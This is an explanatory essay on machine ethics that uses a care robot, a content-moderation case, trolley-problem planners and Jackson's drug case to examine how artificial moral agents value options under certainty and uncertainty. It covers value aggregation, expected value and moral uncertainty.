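# The Moral Value of Options under Certain and Uncertain Outcomes in Machine Ethics

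## Options, outcomes and moral factors

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that aims to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Anderson and Anderson describe it in *Machine Ethics* as giving the machine itself ethical principles or a procedure for working through a dilemma. Rules for a machine's users, by contrast, leave the moral burden with those users. The purposes of machine ethics, according to Olson (2026) in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, are to make AI agents safer and to understand morality better. Researchers call the kind of machine they want to build an artificial moral agent, which *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) defines as an AI system that makes moral decisions without human intervention or has some capacity for moral reasoning.

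Many machines have moral effects even though their software contains no ethics. An aircraft autopilot, for example, keeps passengers safe because its designers made it reliable. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, describes the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit ethical agents, such as the autopilot, and explicit ethical agents, which have moral premises in their programming or reasoning.

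An explicit ethical agent has to compare the things it could do, so it needs a statement of how good or bad each one is. If its designers do not write one down, the program will still contain a trade-off, hidden in a threshold or a reward signal where nobody can question it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a similar point about systems that learn their behaviour from the preferences of many people. Someone still has to choose whose preferences count and how to combine them, so the moral choice is only less visible. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act has a moral side too. Inaction also gives up whatever good the machine could have done. Both points count against the proposal, made by some writers, to forbid a machine to act autonomously where people disagree about the right course.

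### A robot at the bathroom door

Suppose a care robot in the flat of an elderly woman who lives alone detects a thud from the bathroom. It calls out and gets no answer. It can open the door and go in, or it can stay outside and ring her daughter, who needs forty minutes to get there. Each of these is an option, meaning an action or policy open to the machine in the situation. Staying outside needs a value just as going in does.

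Suppose first that a pressure sensor in the floor confirms that she has fallen and cannot get up. Each option then has a single outcome, meaning one complete way for things to turn out. If the robot goes in, it helps her up within a minute, and its camera captures images of her undressed. If it stays out, she lies on the tiles for forty minutes, cold and in pain.

Moral factors are the features of an option or outcome that matter morally, here harm and dignity. A designer might score each factor on a scale from 0 down to −100 for a death, counting only what happens after the fall. Going in might score 0 for harm and −2 for dignity. Staying out might score −30 for harm and −1 for dignity, because lying helpless on the floor is also an indignity. A valuation function is a rule that gives each option a moral value, either as a single number or as a list of numbers like these. Value aggregation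 is the merging of several factors, or the effects on several people, into one evaluation, and designers can choose among several rules for it.

Real systems have used such lists. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scores six actions of an eldercare robot on seven duties, including honouring commitments, doing good to the patient, respecting autonomy and keeping the robot ready for work. In the example given, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments, −1 for readiness, −1 for good to the patient and 0 for the other duties. Warning the patient scores −1 on autonomy, and notifying someone scores −2. The robot uses its principle to compare the actions' scores and chooses the reminder. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the use of this approach in a simulated robot and a physical one.

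The choice of moral factors depends partly on moral theory. According to consequentialism, only an option's consequences make it right or wrong, and in the theory's usual form the right option is the one that produces the most well-being. In deontology, an option is right if it follows the moral rules or duties that apply to it. A deontologist will therefore want factors that describe the act as well as its results. Olson adds that many systems built from rules about actions, such as a rule against harming, ignore the purpose of the action. For example, a robot makes the same movement whether it opens the bathroom door to help or to film.

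Without the floor sensor, a fall is uncertain, so each option has two possible outcomes. The thud may have been a shampoo bottle, and running water may have drowned out the robot's call. The assumed probability of a fall is 0.1.

| Option | She has fallen (probability 0.1) | She has not fallen (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Go in | She gets help at once; the robot sees her undressed | Nobody needed help; the robot sees her undressed |
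| Stay out and ring the daughter | She lies on the floor for forty minutes | She finishes her shower in peace |

The probabilities are the same in both rows because opening the door does not change whether she fell. Probabilities often differ between options, as when driving faster makes a crash more likely. The four cells are scored as before, but each option's two values must then be combined into one. This is uncertainty aggregation. The usual rule is expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results.

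The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates what an agent ought to do given the facts from what it ought to do given its beliefs or its evidence. If the robot goes in and finds her in the shower, unhurt and furious, then it should have stayed outside given the facts, but going in may well have been right given its evidence. A machine lacks the facts when it chooses, so it can only follow a standard based on its beliefs or evidence. The value of an option under uncertainty therefore has to depend on those beliefs or that evidence.

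### Evaluation, assessment and decision

An option's moral value does not by itself determine what the machine may do. Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral choice into three stages: evaluation, assessment and decision. They start with a decision situation that has a finite set of options A, a context c, and a set F of factors that might matter.

Evaluation identifies the morally relevant factors and uses them to give each option a moral standing. A function f_M takes an option and the context and returns the relevant factors, a subset of F. For the robot at the door, f_M(go in, c) might be {harm, dignity}, which omits irrelevant details such as the squeaking hinge and the colour of the tiles. The valuation function v_M takes the option and its relevant factors and returns one or more numbers, such as (0, −2) for going in when the woman has fallen and (−30, −1) for staying out. Numbers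 are convenient, but Baum and Slavkovik require only enough structure to compare options, so a partial ranking in words can be enough.

Assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. The function a_M returns the set of permissible options, A_P. If the designers forbid any option that leaves a person with a harm score below −20, A_P contains only the option of going in.

In the decision stage, a function d_M selects which option or options in A_P to carry out. It can use considerations with no moral weight, such as battery use or speed, provided they do not override the moral limits. If A_P is empty, d_M needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or deferring action.

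In their formal definition for value-based choices, Baum and Slavkovik write v_M as the first step inside a_M, followed by a filter on the resulting values, but their prose description places the valuing of options in the evaluation stage. The prose version is the better guide, because how good an option is and whether the machine may take it are separate questions, and the same values can lead to different verdicts on permissibility. In their example, a content-moderation system must either remove or leave up the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Leaving it up earns two favourable marks (the picture is in the public domain and is a historical document) and one unfavourable mark (it shows a naked child). Removing it earns one favourable and one unfavourable mark. Given these same marks, only leaving the picture up is permissible if an option needs two favourable marks, and neither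 option is permissible if any unfavourable mark rules an option out.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that a machine should first filter out impermissible options and then pursue its goals among the rest, rather than simply take the option with the highest value. Their example is a battery-powered hospital robot that serves up to three patients. One patient needs resuscitation now. The robot has enough charge to do it, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely later. With suitable probabilities, leaving to recharge has the higher expected utility. Baum and colleagues hold that the robot should still resuscitate the patient, and that even those who disagree should not want a robot that would leave to be built, since nobody who saw it leave would trust it again.

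A consequentialist can answer that the loss of trust is a bad consequence, which a proper valuation would include. Baum and colleagues grant that this might work for a full moral agent able to foresee such effects, but they deny that present machines are such agents. The case for a separate filter is partly practical, because people want guarantees about forbidden actions before the machine starts work. But valuation is still necessary with a filter. In the hospital, the filter requires the robot to answer a request if the task behind it has high priority, so somebody must already have ranked the tasks. The robot must also know which task it faces, but by design it does not, because requests arrive without their priority. If patients could set the priority, they would be tempted to mark even a request for a glass of water as urgent.

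### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what is right

The hospital robot at the bathroom door cannot tell whether the woman has fallen. Baum and Slavkovik call this descriptive uncertainty, which is incomplete information about the context, the options, their likely outcomes or what the people involved want. This report calls it outcome uncertainty because these gaps affect the value of an option through what the option may lead to. Moral uncertainty is a lack of agreement or clear guidance on which principles or values should govern the choice. A better floor sensor would not reduce the moral uncertainty about whether being seen by a machine is an indignity at all, and how much of that indignity a given amount of pain outweighs.

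Baum and Slavkovik's rule for uncertainty aggregation covers both at once by assigning a joint probability to each pairing of a context with a moral view. This requires a common scale for rival moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how hard such a scale is to find, since nothing obvious determines whether four extra deaths in a utilitarian's reckoning weigh more or less than one broken prohibition in a deontologist's. From here on, the subject is outcome uncertainty, with the moral factors taken as given. The question is how their value carries over from certain outcomes to ones that are only probable.

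Many philosophers have thought that judging options with uncertain outcomes needs no moral input beyond judgments about certain ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a conventional division of labour, in which moral philosophy judges well-determined situations and decision theory adds the probabilities. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), citing the philosopher J. E. J. Altham, suggests that this belief may explain a gap in moral theory concerning uncertain situations, and attributes the scarcity of work on uncertainty in machine ethics largely to that gap. The encyclopedia entry gives reason to doubt the division. Throwing a brick from a tall building onto a person differs morally from throwing one without checking whether anybody is below, and the difference is not just in the probability of a death.

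### Known and unknown probabilities

The figure of 0.1 for a fall had no source. Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no probabilistic information. Elsewhere, "risk" means a possible bad outcome with a known or estimated probability, or, among engineers, that probability multiplied by the severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, strictly, only idealised dice and coins have fully known probabilities. In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson compares known probabilities to the roulette table and unknown ones to a jungle that may hold unknown dangers, and thinks life is usually more like the jungle.

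In practice, the difference between known and unknown probabilities is one of degree. Engineers can treat a component's failure rate as known if it has a long service record, but not if it is an expert's guess about a new component. A robot in its first week in a strange flat is closer to the second case. Its designers might be able to say only that the probability of a fall lies between 0.02 and 0.3. If the scores above are simply added together, going in has the higher expected value at 0.3, while staying out has the higher expected value at 0.02. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three responses to such a result: that what the agent ought to do is indeterminate, that either option is permissible, or that a further rule, such as one averse to ambiguity, still yields a verdict. Engineers have no settled practice either. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*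 (2026) lists as an open research question whether probabilities, fuzzy values or another representation of uncertainty best suits ethical reasoning. Baum and colleagues give their hospital robot justified probabilities from the outset and leave cases without them to later work.

According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), most existing approaches either assume that every action has one determinate result or maximise expected utility. The paper places several planners that compare plans by ranked rules or principles in the first group, and the Utilibot project in the second. Utilibot is a design for household robots that represents uncertain knowledge as probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. Other systems add moral penalties or a moral constraint but still handle uncertain outcomes by taking the expectation.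 The paper mentions one exception, a method for settings with several agents that uses no probabilities and treats the unknown actions of the others optimistically, pessimistically or so as to avoid blame.

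## Valuing an option when its outcome is certain

When each option has one known outcome, the machine only has to combine the moral factors, but how it combines them can still change the verdict. In Baum and Slavkovik's "Napalm Girl" example, the facts stay fixed while the rule for combining the factors varies. The context is a news article on the dangers of chemical weapons, and three features of the picture count for or against each option.

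| Option | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is a historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Counting the favourable marks gives 1 for removal and 2 for leaving the post up. A different rule gives each option the mark of its most decisive factor. Baum and Slavkovik suppose that history is decisive for removal and nakedness for leaving the post up, so both options score a minus and tie. Removal would win if nakedness were decisive for both options, and leaving the post up would win if history were. Permissibility also depends on the rule, since leaving the post up passes the threshold of two favourable marks but fails the veto on unfavourable ones.

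The choice of factors matters as much as the rule. The woman in the picture is still alive, which Baum and Slavkovik mention as a moral consideration but leave out of the table. Adding it, with a plus for removal and a minus for leaving the post up, would make the count 2 against 2. Their formal list also names nakedness as the only relevant factor for removal, although the table gives removal a minus for suppressing a historical document. A machine that followed the list would find no minus for removal, so the veto would not rule removal out.

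### Four conditions on value aggregation

Baum and Slavkovik set minimum conditions for value aggregation functions rather than picking one. Such a function takes a list of values of any length and returns a single value. The table shows whether three familiar functions meet these conditions, with 0 as the neutral value.

| Condition | Requirement | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
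| Idempotence | A list with one item has the value of that item | (4) gives 4 | (4) gives 4 | (4) gives 4 |
| Neutrality | Adding a neutral item changes nothing | (4, 0) gives 4 | (4, 0) gives 2: fails | (4, 0) gives 0: fails |
| Positive responsiveness | Adding a positive item raises the result | (4, 1) gives 5 | (4, 1) gives 2.5: fails | (4, 1) gives 1: fails |
| Pareto | Raising one item never lowers the result | (4, 3) gives 7, above 5 for (4, 1) | 3.5, above 2.5 | 3, above 1 |

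The failures would matter in practice. Under the average, an option with one good feature loses half its value when someone lists an irrelevant feature beside it. Under the minimum, adding a second, smaller benefit lowers the option's value.

Other rules besides addition meet all four conditions. For example, a designer could cube each value, add the cubes and take the cube root, which gives large values more influence. Under addition, a hundred losses of −2 come to −200, far worse than a single loss of −10. Under the cube rule, they come to about −9.3, slightly less bad than the single loss. So the conditions don't determine how many small harms outweigh a large one. They also don't require anonymity, which means that the order of the items makes no difference. Anonymity is attractive when the items are people whom the machine should treat alike, but less so when they are different considerations,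 such as harm and dignity.

Baum and Slavkovik define moral values on a closed numerical range, such as [0, 1] or [−1, 1]. They do not mention a further difficulty, which is that no function can satisfy all four conditions on such a range. If a single factor has the top value, 1, the result is 1 by idempotence. If another good factor, worth 0.5, is added, positive responsiveness requires a result greater than 1, which is outside the range.

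A designer can solve this problem in several ways. One is to let the result exceed the scale of the individual factors, as a sum does. Another is to cap the sum at 1 and require only that a good factor never lower the result, but then two options at the cap tie even if one is plainly better. A third is to exclude the endpoints from the range and combine two values x and y as (x + y)/(1 + xy). Two factors worth 0.5 then give 0.8, a third such factor brings the result to about 0.93, and no finite list of good factors reaches 1. However, no single factor can then have a perfect score.

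On a scale for harms alone, such as the care robot's range from 0 down to −100, the minimum passes all four conditions. The scale has no positive values, so positive responsiveness never applies, and adding a neutral 0 cannot lower the minimum. However, the minimum rates ten deaths at −100 each no worse than one. A designer who wants every additional harm to count must also require that adding a bad factor lowers the result. A scale with a floor cannot satisfy both this condition and idempotence, for the same reason as before.

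### Values without a common unit

Adding up factors assumes that they are amounts of something comparable. In the photograph case, Baum and Slavkovik connect the child's nakedness with dignity and privacy, the public domain with rights of access, and the historical record with truth and collective memory. Some philosophers think values this different are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured in a common unit.

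A standard test for incommensurability is to improve one option slightly and check whether it becomes better than the other. Suppose a moderator has thought hard about the picture and finds neither option better. An editor then adds a caption explaining the picture's history, which makes leaving it up slightly better than before. If the two options had been equal in value, this improvement would make leaving it up the better one. So if the moderator still finds neither option better, the two were not equal. Single numbers cannot represent this relation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

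One reply is that the moderator may be unsure of the exact values. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant hills is higher still cannot tell after a centimetre of soil is added to one, yet both hills have a height. Another reply is that the machine must either remove the picture or leave it up, and over thousands of posts its choices will imply some rate of exchange between dignity and history, so the designers might as well write the rate down. This is a good argument for openness about trade-offs, but it does not prove that the rate is correct, because a machine can choose between two options even when neither is better.

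Baum and Slavkovik's framework also doesn't require a common unit. The valuation function can return a list of values, and the machine can rank lists by lexical priority, comparing the second values only if the first are tied. It can also use a hierarchy that depends on context, such as one in which freedom of expression outweighs privacy only where there is an overriding public interest.

Lexical priority is an odd response to incommensurability, however. If harm ranks above dignity, the care robot should open the bathroom door to prevent a harm of −0.1, no matter how great the indignity. A designer who thought that harm and dignity could not be traded at any rate has adopted the most extreme rate possible. A more modest rule calls an option better only if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. But this rule cannot rank the robot's options even when the woman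 has certainly fallen, because going in scores −2 for dignity and staying out scores −1. Almost everyone would go in, to spare her forty minutes of cold and pain. Incommensurability is therefore a good reason to leave close cases unranked, but not to stop weighing different values altogether.

### Whether the numbers should count

Adding is also controversial when everybody stands to lose the same thing. Baum and Slavkovik name the philosopher John Taurek as the most famous critic of value aggregation, for his article "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). In Taurek's main case, as Lawlor recounts it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs all of a limited supply of a life-saving drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. If each death counts as −100, giving the drug to David scores −500 and giving it to the five scores −100. Taurek would toss a coin, which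 gives each of the six people the same chance of survival.

According to *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012), Taurek reasoned that what matters is a loss to a person, and nobody's loss is larger because other people suffer one too. Five people with a headache each do not add up to one person with a headache five times as bad. Taurek accepted adding when objects are at stake, but thought it was the wrong way to care about people.

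*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates another of Taurek's arguments using two strangers, X and Y. We can save either X's life or Y's arm. Taurek says that Y would be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. He concludes that it cannot be true that we ought to save X's life. Parfit questions the second premise by asking whether some difference between us and Y could explain why we have the duty and Y does not. An obvious candidate is that the arm is Y's own. Many people think that morality lets us give extra weight to our own serious losses, but this would not excuse a bystander or a care robot, since neither would lose an arm. Parfit also argues that Taurek's appeal to equal concern supports the opposite conclusion, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more.

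*Counting the Numbers Fairly* takes a position between Taurek's and simple addition. It grants that five deaths may not be a greater loss to anyone, but objects that the additional people's losses should still count for something. One way to give them weight without adding is to compare losses in pairs. David's death then balances the death of one of the five, leaving four deaths unbalanced.

Of the three rules in the table of conditions, the minimum comes closest to Taurek's view. The worst-off person dies whoever gets the drug, so the options tie. But the minimum also ranks saving all five equal to saving four and pouring the last dose away, since David dies in both cases. The Pareto condition allows this tie because it requires only that the wasteful option not rank higher.

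Nearly everyone, including Taurek's defenders, would say that saving the five is better than saving four of them. But if ties are equalities, saving David is as good as saving the five and as good as saving the four, so saving the five is exactly as good as saving the four. *Don't Count on Taurek* develops an improved version of Michael Otsuka's argument that ignoring the numbers leads to inconsistent choices. A defender can answer the simpler argument above by saying that saving David and saving the five are incomparable, like the moderator's two options, rather than equal. This answer is coherent, but it means that no valuation function with a single number per option can express Taurek's view. A machine built on the view would need a partial ranking, plus a lottery in the decision stage.

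Other philosophers treat the lottery as one consideration among several. Lawlor holds that the number of people saved matters but does not always settle the choice. John Broome considers a lottery fair to some extent and weighs that fairness against the lives lost by using it. Tossing a coin between one person and five saves three people on average, two fewer than giving the drug to the five. Broome thinks this loss already outweighs the gain in fairness.

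The replies to Taurek are strongest when the losses are equal, as in the drug case. They give much less support to adding up enough trivial losses to outweigh one person's death, which Taurek also found repugnant. A designer can accept adding equal losses but reject adding trivial ones to outweigh a death, though plain summation allows both.

### Planners that assume one outcome per action

Several working systems apply these ideas to plans, on the assumption that each action has only one possible result. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) starts from an ordinary planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal, and assigns a utility to each action and each fact. The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in its final state.

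They judge whole plans because an action that looks bad on its own may be a necessary step towards a much better result. But the sum ignores any harm that is over by the end. If the woman lies on the bathroom floor for forty minutes and her daughter then helps her up, the final state may contain nothing bad. To count this harm, the modeller has to add a fact that stays true once it becomes true, such as "she lay on the floor".

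Lindner and colleagues test six principles on two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In both versions, the five people's survival is worth +5 and their deaths −5, while the one person's survival is worth +1 and his death −1. Acting therefore gives a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

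| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state has a higher value | yes | yes |
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | yes | no |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not avoid any harm in the final state | no | no |
| Asimovian | no alternative plan would avoid any harm in the final state | no | no |
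| No instrumental harm | no harm is a means to the goal | yes | no |
| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the final state has positive value | yes | no |

The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids doing nothing, so it leaves no permissible plan in either case. Since the sums are the same in both versions, a rule based only on the value of the final state could not distinguish pulling the lever from pushing the man. The principles that do distinguish them also use the utility of −1 that the modellers assigned to pushing, or the role of the man's death in stopping the trolley.

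The principles also differ in how much computation they need. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls an evaluation local if the machine can judge a decision from its own situation alone, and global if it must compare that situation with others. The deontological check is local and quick because it examines each action in the plan only once. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks must consider everything the machine could have done instead. Lindner and colleagues prove that these two checks are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The other three are co-NP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to confirm once found but may be very hard to find. To check that a plan of twenty actions does no avoidable harm, a program may have to consider leaving out every combination of them, and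 there are more than a million.

A machine cannot decide what to do using only a principle that rules options out. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart-home agent that can reason in two ways. The utilitarian version adds up utilities that change with the context. By default, being able to see has a utility of 10 and using electricity has a utility of -1, so switching on a light is worthwhile in the dark but not in daylight, when people can already see. At night the utility of seeing drops to 0. The Kantian version forbids using a person as a means unless one of the action's goals also benefits that person.

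When children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent switches on the games console to keep the children quiet. The Kantian agent refuses, because this would use the children as a means to a goal that doesn't benefit them. It does switch the console on if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, since the children benefit from those. But on a quiet evening the Kantian rule permits every available action, so the agent is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the Kantian rule to exclude actions first, then use the utilitarian sum to choose among the rest.

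They also proved by model checking, an automated search through all possible runs of a program, that both versions evacuate the house if there is a fire. Such a proof covers only the specified property. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, and call for a more systematic account of the properties it should have.

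An earlier design for unmanned aircraft avoids adding altogether. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2014), rank ethical concerns by gravity and let the aircraft violate one only if it has no more ethical choice. The ranking comes into play when the aircraft's normal plans run out or stop working. In one example, its brakes fail on the runway, and a planner returns three routes:

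| Route | Concerns at risk (4 is the gravest) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft compares the gravest concern on each route and turns left. If it had counted violations instead, it would have continued straight towards the manned aircraft, because that route has only one violation. The ranking doesn't include degrees of severity or probabilities. Brushing against a person and killing one are therefore the same violation. The planner lists the concerns that a route risks violating, and the aircraft treats each as violated, whether the collision is nearly certain or very unlikely.

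## Expected value and its difficulties

The unmanned aircraft with failed brakes could not distinguish a nearly certain collision from a very unlikely one. Multiplying the gravity rank of each collision by its probability would be an unsuitable fix, because the ranks only put the four concerns in order. A collision with a person ranks 3 and damage to the aircraft ranks 1, but this does not mean that the collision is three times as grave. The numbers 1, 2, 50 and 1,000 would have given the same order.

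A machine that knows what each option will lead to only needs a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose one designer gives the best, middle and worst outcomes the values 10, 4 and 0, while another gives them 10, 8 and 0. Under certainty, their machines make the same choices. Now suppose each machine must choose between the middle outcome and a fair coin toss that leads to the best outcome on heads and the worst on tails. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is more than 4 but less than 8, so the first machine tosses the coin and the second takes the middle outcome. Values are called ordinal if they express only an order, and cardinal if the distances between them are also meaningful. Averaging makes sense only for cardinal values.

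Decision theorists measure the distances between options by asking people about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its value is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the distances are not.

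The lottery test reveals a fault in the care robot's scores that did not matter while outcomes were certain. The designer scored forty minutes on the bathroom floor at −30 for harm and death at −100. As cardinal values, these make the wait as bad as a 30 per cent chance of death, a risk hardly anyone would take to avoid it. If the woman would accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance of death, and the wait stays at −30, death should be scored at −300,000. The dignity score needs the same check. A score of −2 makes the indignity of the robot seeing her undressed as bad as a one-in-fifteen chance of the forty minutes of cold and pain, and she may not agree.

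The expected value of an option a is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the machine takes a, and v(o) is the value of o. With harm and dignity added together, going in is worth −2 whether or not the woman has fallen. Staying out is worth −31 if she has fallen and 0 if she has not. At a probability of 0.1, staying out has an expected value of −3.1, so the robot goes in. It does so whenever the probability of a fall is above 2/31, or about 6.5 per cent.

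### Jackson's three drugs

Arguments for weighting values by probability often start from a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor, Jill, must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot find out which. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

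| Drug | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Jill should prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug for her patient and B has an even chance of being the best. The case is therefore a counterexample to the rule of choosing the option most likely to turn out best. People would also blame Jill for prescribing B even if the patient recovered.

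Philosophers disagree about which standard has priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Peter Graham and Julia Driver favour what is best given the facts, James Hudson favours what is best given the agent's beliefs, and Michael Zimmerman favours what is best given the evidence. Others, including Derek Parfit, accept several senses of "ought". The difference between belief and evidence has practical consequences for a machine. An overconfident robot might put the chance of a fall at 0.01 when its sensor data support 0.2. If it then stays outside, it does well by the standard of its beliefs but badly by the standard of its evidence, a fault its designers can correct.

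The numbers in the drug case are as doubtful as those in the robot case. If Jill had evidence that B was the cure, B would have a higher expected utility than A once its probability of being the cure passed 95 per cent. Choosing B could then mean taking almost a 5 per cent risk of killing someone for the sake of clearer skin. If death were valued at −100,000, the probability would have to pass about 99.99 per cent, which is more sensible. Drug A wins the original case on either set of numbers, and also under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. So Jackson's case supports taking the seriousness of outcomes into account, but it does not show that averaging is the right way to do so.

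### The axioms and what "utility" means

The main argument for averaging comes from theorems that derive it from simpler principles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous one in 1944. It applies to anyone who ranks lotteries in a way that meets four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
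- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true after both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

If a ranking meets all four conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the theory in terms of what an agent ought to do rather than what the agent prefers. John Harsanyi used expected utility theory, together with premises about impartiality and people's prospects, to derive a form of utilitarianism.

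Each condition has its own defence. For example, an agent who violates transitivity can accept a series of trades that is certain to lose her money. If she finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and yet A better than C, she should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She then has A again, but less money. Completeness is harder to defend, since the moderator who found the two options for the photograph incomparable does not seem irrational.

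"Utility" in these theorems does not mean well-being and has no direct connection with utilitarianism. It need not even measure how good an outcome is. Suppose a rescue robot can either save four people for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of saving ten people or none. If utility is the number of people saved, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. If utility is the square root of that number, the certain rescue has the higher expected utility, 2 compared with about 1.58. A robot that maximizes expected utility obeys all four axioms in either case.

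The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives numerical utilities from an existing ranking of lotteries, so it does not prove that a designer who starts with scores for harm and dignity should rank risky options by averaging those scores. To justify averaging, the designer must also assume that the scores already measure utility, which amounts to neither avoiding nor seeking risk in moral value itself. The term "expected value", as opposed to "expected utility", is accurate only under this assumption.

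The axioms also don't specify how a machine should reach its choices. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of right, which states what makes an option right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. A care robot could follow a rule of going in whenever thirty seconds of silence follow a thud, without calculating anything. Over many thuds, this rule might come closer to the highest expected value than a calculation from inaccurate probabilities would. The complaint that nobody can work out all the consequences of an action is therefore mainly an objection to using expected value as a decision procedure.

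Baum and Slavkovik think that finding adequate procedures is the harder task for machine ethics. Defenders of expected value still have to say which procedures perform well by that criterion, and long-term effects make this hard even to estimate. Machines have one advantage here, because a designer chooses a rule for thousands of similar occasions and can check the near-term results.

### Averaging over moral theories as well

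Baum and Slavkovik extend expected value from factual to moral uncertainty. Their formula is

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c).

Here c is a context the machine may be in, v is a valuation function that represents one moral theory, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the actual context and v represents the right theory. The sum is over all pairs (c, v). If the machine is certain of one theory, the formula reduces to ordinary expected value.

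The formula uses the same probabilities for every option, which works for the robot at the bathroom door. For a car choosing its speed, the contexts have to describe things that the speed doesn't affect, such as whether a child is about to step out twenty metres ahead. Leonard Savage's decision theory also uses probabilities that don't depend on the option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while Richard Jeffrey's uses the probability of each outcome given the option.

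A more serious assumption is that rival moral theories can be compared on a common scale. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to a fall, and equal probability to the view that only harm matters and the view that only dignity matters.

| | Go in | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm view | 0 | −3 |
| Dignity view | −2 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | −1 | −1.55 |
| Dignity view, numbers multiplied by 10 | −20 | −1 |
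| Average after the multiplication | −10 | −2 |

The robot goes in under the original numbers and stays out after the multiplication. But the multiplication doesn't change how the dignity view ranks any option or lottery, because the unit of a cardinal scale is arbitrary.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose rescaling the theories so that their values vary equally across all possible options. However, there are infinitely many possible options, and someone must decide how much each region of them counts. Some theories also have no numerical values to rescale. Kantian ethics, for example, classifies acts as satisfying or violating the moral law, without making murder, say, ten times as wrong as a lie. Kolker and colleagues point out that each theory needs its own representation of the situation, such as numerical values for utilitarianism, duties for deontology and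 moral character for virtue ethics.

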